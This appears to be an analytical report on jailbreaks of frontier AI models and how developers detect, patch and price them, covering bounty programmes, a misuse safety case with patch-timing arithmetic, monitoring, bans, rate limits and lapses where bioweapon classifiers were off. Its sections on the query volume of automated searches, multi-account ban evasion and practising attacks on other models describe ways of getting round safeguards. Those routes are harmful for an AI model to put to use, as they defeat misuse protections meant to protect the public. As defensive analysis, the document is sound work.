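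Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing to people who submit them. It runs on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms because anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. But *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by its method above $14,200. That is a lot for a volunteer to spend, so the programme may attract mostly narrow jailbreaks that are cheap to find.

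The CBRN bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI have stricter terms. Researchers must apply, sign an NDA and accept the company's judgement under a grading system they can't see. Participants need Anthropic's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Companies have good reason to keep working CBRN jailbreaks secret, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements go further than safety requires and mainly protect the companies' reputations. They also report that some skilled people refuse to take part. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers, so he knows these arrangements first-hand and has an interest in how they change.

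Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe a jailbreak method there and no confirmation that anyone had received the complaint. They suggest that companies may not respond partly because they fear lawsuits, since recording a danger creates evidence that the company knew about it. They say that even at companies that do respond, staff dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix.

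NDAs may also delay fixes at other companies. If a jailbreak works on several models, a researcher who reports it to one developer may not be allowed to warn the others. The first company might then patch it within days while it still works on the other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a channel for its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to share information about threats. SpaceXAI isn't a member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much companies use the channel.

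Companies that investigate a jailbreak may still find it hard to tell when it was first used. Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If it learns of a jailbreak that people have been using for two months, the earliest evidence may be gone.

Software companies faced many of the same problems decades ago. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of software flaws, passed them to every affected company and arranged for publication after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would grade each report independently and publish each model's average fix time. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to the CERT center. The tool will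 affect fix times only if AI companies act on the reports.

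## Risk models that count patch speed, and ways to slow the search

A developer whose model still has jailbreaks can argue that misuse would take so long that few people would complete it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds this argument for a hypothetical company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the company must show that its AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of large-scale harm, measured for example in expected deaths per year.

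### From red-team hours to expected harm

The safety case covers only misuse attempts that last more than two weeks and are made by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) tries to get answers to them. Each answer scores from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The developer plots how many requests each red teamer got through against the hours they spent. Combining these curves gives E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

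The next step converts that time into a chance of success. Let Q be the number of requests per day that a novice would make to an unguarded model, and p(t) the chance that an attempt has succeeded after time t. Clymer and colleagues assume that:

p(guarded)(r/Q + E(r)) = p(unguarded)(r/Q)

The novice learns the same things in the same order but takes longer. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the novice can use three a day. An unguarded model would supply them in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 100 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 120 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards.

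How much harm this prevents depends on how long people persist. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a success (D) and the spread of times that people are willing to spend, f(t). The expected harm per year is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

If half of all attempts would last at least 20 days but only one in 20 would last at least 120, the safeguards cut the number of novices who get all 60 answers by a factor of ten. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist, because some novices might succeed without it.

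Most of these inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. For example, the model counts only lost time, although a jailbreak may also make the answers worse. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology, who had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Those who used a jailbreak on a guarded model did no better than those with only internet search, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. With eight people per group and a single jailbreak, this is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns against applying it to all jailbreaks. By contrast, AISI's universal jailbreaks left models almost as accurate as before.

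### Testing patches that arrive every 24 hours

The hypothetical company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. It trains them on jailbreaks that its classifiers caught, that people posted online or that bounty hunters reported.

An ordinary red-team exercise would make these patches look nearly useless, because a red teamer has no other work to do and could use a universal jailbreak on every request in the test set before the patch arrived. A real novice with the same jailbreak would also have to work on the rest of the project, and so might benefit from only a few answers before the patch arrived.

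Clymer and colleagues therefore change the schedule for the test. The developer patches after 24 hours or after a red teamer gets N requests answered, whichever comes first. N is the most answers a misuser could benefit from in a day, which is three in their example. After three successes, the red teamer has to get past the updated safeguards, as the novice would the next day.

This correction is fair only if N is right. If real attackers could use 30 answers a day, the test would apply patches ten times too early and overstate how long misuse takes. The test also makes detection too easy because red teamers, unlike real attackers, submit their answers for grading, so the developer knows about every success.

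The red team may also find so few jailbreaks that the result depends on luck. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak into several variants and giving each variant to a different red teamer. Each variant is then a separate trial of what could happen between discovery and patch, which makes the average more reliable. But each set of variants comes from a single jailbreak, so it tests how well the patch handles mutations and provides little evidence about unfamiliar techniques.

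The company also gives itself a month to fix the whole deployment if its estimate of risk is on course to exceed the threshold. A bounty programme could keep that estimate up to date, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Misuse attempts take a long time, so the risk rose gradually and crossed the threshold after three months. The company would have had time to restrict access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

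The three-month figure depends on example settings, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak's release doesn't attract more attackers. That assumption seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news.

### How much an attacker gets before a patch

A small example shows how these quantities interact. Suppose again that a project needs 60 answers. The attacker can use q answers a day, and the patch arrives L days after the jailbreak's first use if the developer notices it. Let d be the chance that the developer notices before the project ends. A jailbreak that the developer notices yields qL answers, and one that it misses yields all 60. The average is:

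dqL + 60(1 − d)

| Useful answers per day (q) | Patch latency in days (L) | Chance of detection (d) | Answers before a patch | Average answers | Chance of getting all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 3 | 8.7 | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 90% | 30 | 33 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 90% | 30 | 33 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 31.5 | 50% |

A developer that detects 90% of jailbreaks and patches them in ten days gets a similar average to one that detects 50% and patches them in one day, but the second lets the attacker finish the project five times as often. Once patches arrive well before the project ends, only better detection, not faster patching, lowers the chance that a single jailbreak is enough to finish it.

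Faster patches force the attacker to find new jailbreaks more often. If the developer notices every jailbreak and patches it within a day, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks. The four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge spent an average of 50 hours each. At that rate, 20 jailbreaks would take 1,000 hours, which is the 100 extra days in the earlier example if the attacker worked ten hours a day. If each patch took ten days, the attacker would need only two jailbreaks, which would take 100 hours.

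That tenfold difference assumes that each patch forces the attacker to restart the search. If a mutation took an hour to find, the attacker would need 50 hours for the first jailbreak and 19 for the rest, or 69 in total. Daily patches with poor coverage would then protect less than ten-day patches that closed whole families.

The same challenge gives some support for the allowance of three answers a day. Anthropic found that people who already had seven of the eight answers still needed at least three hours of work to get the last one. If every question took that long, someone working ten hours a day would get about three answers. The challenge used older classifiers, though, and a better jailbreak might not need reworking between questions.

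### Spotting a search by its failures

The developer can also make each search slower or riskier. Most jailbreaks tried in an automated search fail, and a developer that links the failed attempts can recognise the search before it succeeds. Suppose a biology student sends 20 messages a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them. The student is blocked once every five days. A program that sends 1,000 messages a day, half of which are blocked, gets 500 blocks a day. The developer can't tell much about either user from a single block, but can easily tell them apart after a week.

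AISI's automated attack of February 2026 produced many flagged queries, which is good evidence that monitoring could catch that kind of search. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring could catch a search that needs only a hundred queries, or someone using a jailbreak that another person found, because neither produces many failures.

Anthropic's experience with offline monitoring, which was part of its 2025 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, is less encouraging than the arithmetic. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic says it gave this monitoring less priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". It doesn't explain whether the monitor missed jailbreaks, raised too many false alarms or found things that staff couldn't act on. Even so, Anthropic lists offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards.

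Honest users lose some privacy to monitoring, because the company has to keep their messages long enough to link them to one another. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in April 2026 the company finished an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards.

### Bans, rate limits and identity checks

How much a ban slows an attacker depends on how hard it is to get another account. If a company closed an account after 100 blocked messages, and half of the 660,000 queries in AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers had been blocked, the search would have used up 3,300 accounts. If each replacement cost $10 in money and effort, the total would be $33,000, which is a hundred times the cost of the queries and more than the novice in the safety case can spend. If accounts were free and instant to replace, the bans would have added almost nothing to the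 cost of the attack.

Clymer and colleagues propose directly measuring how long bans delay attackers. A separate red team would try to regain access after being banned, experts would adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use, and the developer would add the resulting delay to the main red team's hours. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test. AISI's testers were exempt from bans, so the best-known timings don't include this delay.

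Companies close accounts for misuse. A threat intelligence report from Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company said it blocked each malicious activity it identified (Associated Press, 2026). Without a count of the activity Anthropic missed, we can't tell from this how much bans reduce misuse.

Even an accurate system for banning accounts will flag mostly honest people if misuse is rare. If 100 of a million users are trying to build a weapon, a system that catches 90 of them and flags one honest user in 1,000 will flag about 1,000 honest users, who will make up about 11 of every 12 people flagged. The hypothetical company in the safety case therefore first suspends the account temporarily, then warns the user, and only then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases before the company reports anyone to the authorities.

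Rate limits slow the searches that need the most queries. At 1,000 messages a day, a search of 660,000 would take one account almost two years. With 100 accounts it would take about a week, so a per-account limit, like a ban, depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. A search that needs 120 queries, as PAIR did on GPT-4 in 2023, would fit within one day's limit. Lowering the limit to 50 a day would stretch that search to three days, but it would also stop a programmer whose coding agent makes hundreds of calls an hour. No public test measures how much a rate limit delays a skilled attacker on a current model.

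Identity checks make bans and rate limits harder to escape, and they let a company offer sensitive capabilities only to selected people. Anthropic vets users for exemptions from its classifiers when their work requires biology answers that the classifiers would block. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting a separate product for Americans with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, rather than to the whole organisation, as it did before. This reduces the number of accounts worth stealing, but each researcher now has to wait for individual approval. Anthropic considers misuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible", and it expects to grant more of them.

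### Gaps the developer doesn't notice

Anthropic's 2025 forecast that universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would rarely be public has held up well. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of none that had become public in more than six months.

The same report is less reassuring about jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers found privately. These took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, though it had fixed all but the most recent. Firms that search criminal forums on Anthropic's behalf found no universal jailbreaks there, but the company can't tell whether none existed or the firms failed to reach the places where people trade them. In the λτ model's terms, public finds were rarer than expected and τ was longer.

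Anthropic's main answer is that many of these jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also block others that nobody has reported. More than 100 people also take part in its bounty program each month, and it has raised the top bounty to $45,000. That is more than a novice with $30,000 could pay for a jailbreak, although a criminal could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers.

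The safety case needs a red team at least as good as the attackers. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and doubts that AISI is near the limit of what is possible. If so, a risk estimate based mainly on bounty reports would be too low.

Some of the largest gaps involve no jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report disclosed that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' replies. The gap covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had checked the contractors' backgrounds,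 but many of the checks were too loose to stop even a low-skilled attacker.

Anthropic later had a model search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-team conversations, and found no clear misuse. But the company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low.

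In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. After an outsider tipped off the company and it understood the problem, it contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes. That is less than half a percent of the two weeks, so responding in nine minutes would have barely shortened the exposure. Hours of red-teaming couldn't have revealed either gap, because the safety case assumes that the tested safeguards also run on everything the company deploys.

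### Searches and copies outside the developer's control

Monitoring, bans and rate limits act only on messages that reach the developer. If an attacker practises on another model, the developer sees nothing until the first attempt on the real target. Laboratory results vary widely on how well jailbreaks transfer between models, so this practice may save an attacker most of the work or almost none. The safety case can account for it because the red team may use any resource that a novice could, including other AI models, but the measured hours will be realistic only if the red team does practise on other models.

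The argument fails if a model's weights are stolen, because the developer can't patch the thief's copy. Anthropic believes its security would stop most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgement. Most novices could not steal a model themselves, so they would need someone else to steal it and share it widely without the company noticing, which Anthropic considers unlikely.

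The safety case subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. If another company deliberately releases the weights of an equally capable model, that background risk rises and the assistant's measured contribution to risk falls, even though the world has become more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their case but suggest that developers of such models might argue that AI will help society withstand misuse, for example by finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure.

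### Harm that needs only a few answers

In the numerical example, the attacker gets three answers even with perfect detection and a one-day patch. If the attacker needs only three, the patch comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop this quickly as an open problem.

Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It admits that its safeguards are less certain to stop someone who gets a detailed plan in one session and carries it out without further help. thezvi considers this a serious possibility, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems that a single conversation could solve. They disagree about how weapons projects fail, which data on jailbreaks can't resolve.

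The argument probably applies less well to cyberattacks than to biological weapons, because no laboratory work limits how many answers a cyberattacker can use in a day. Anthropic also warns in its threat intelligence report that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If a model can find a flaw and write the code to exploit it within hours, a daily patch may come too late. For such tasks, the developer has to rely on making the first jailbreak hard to find or on checking who gets access to the capability.
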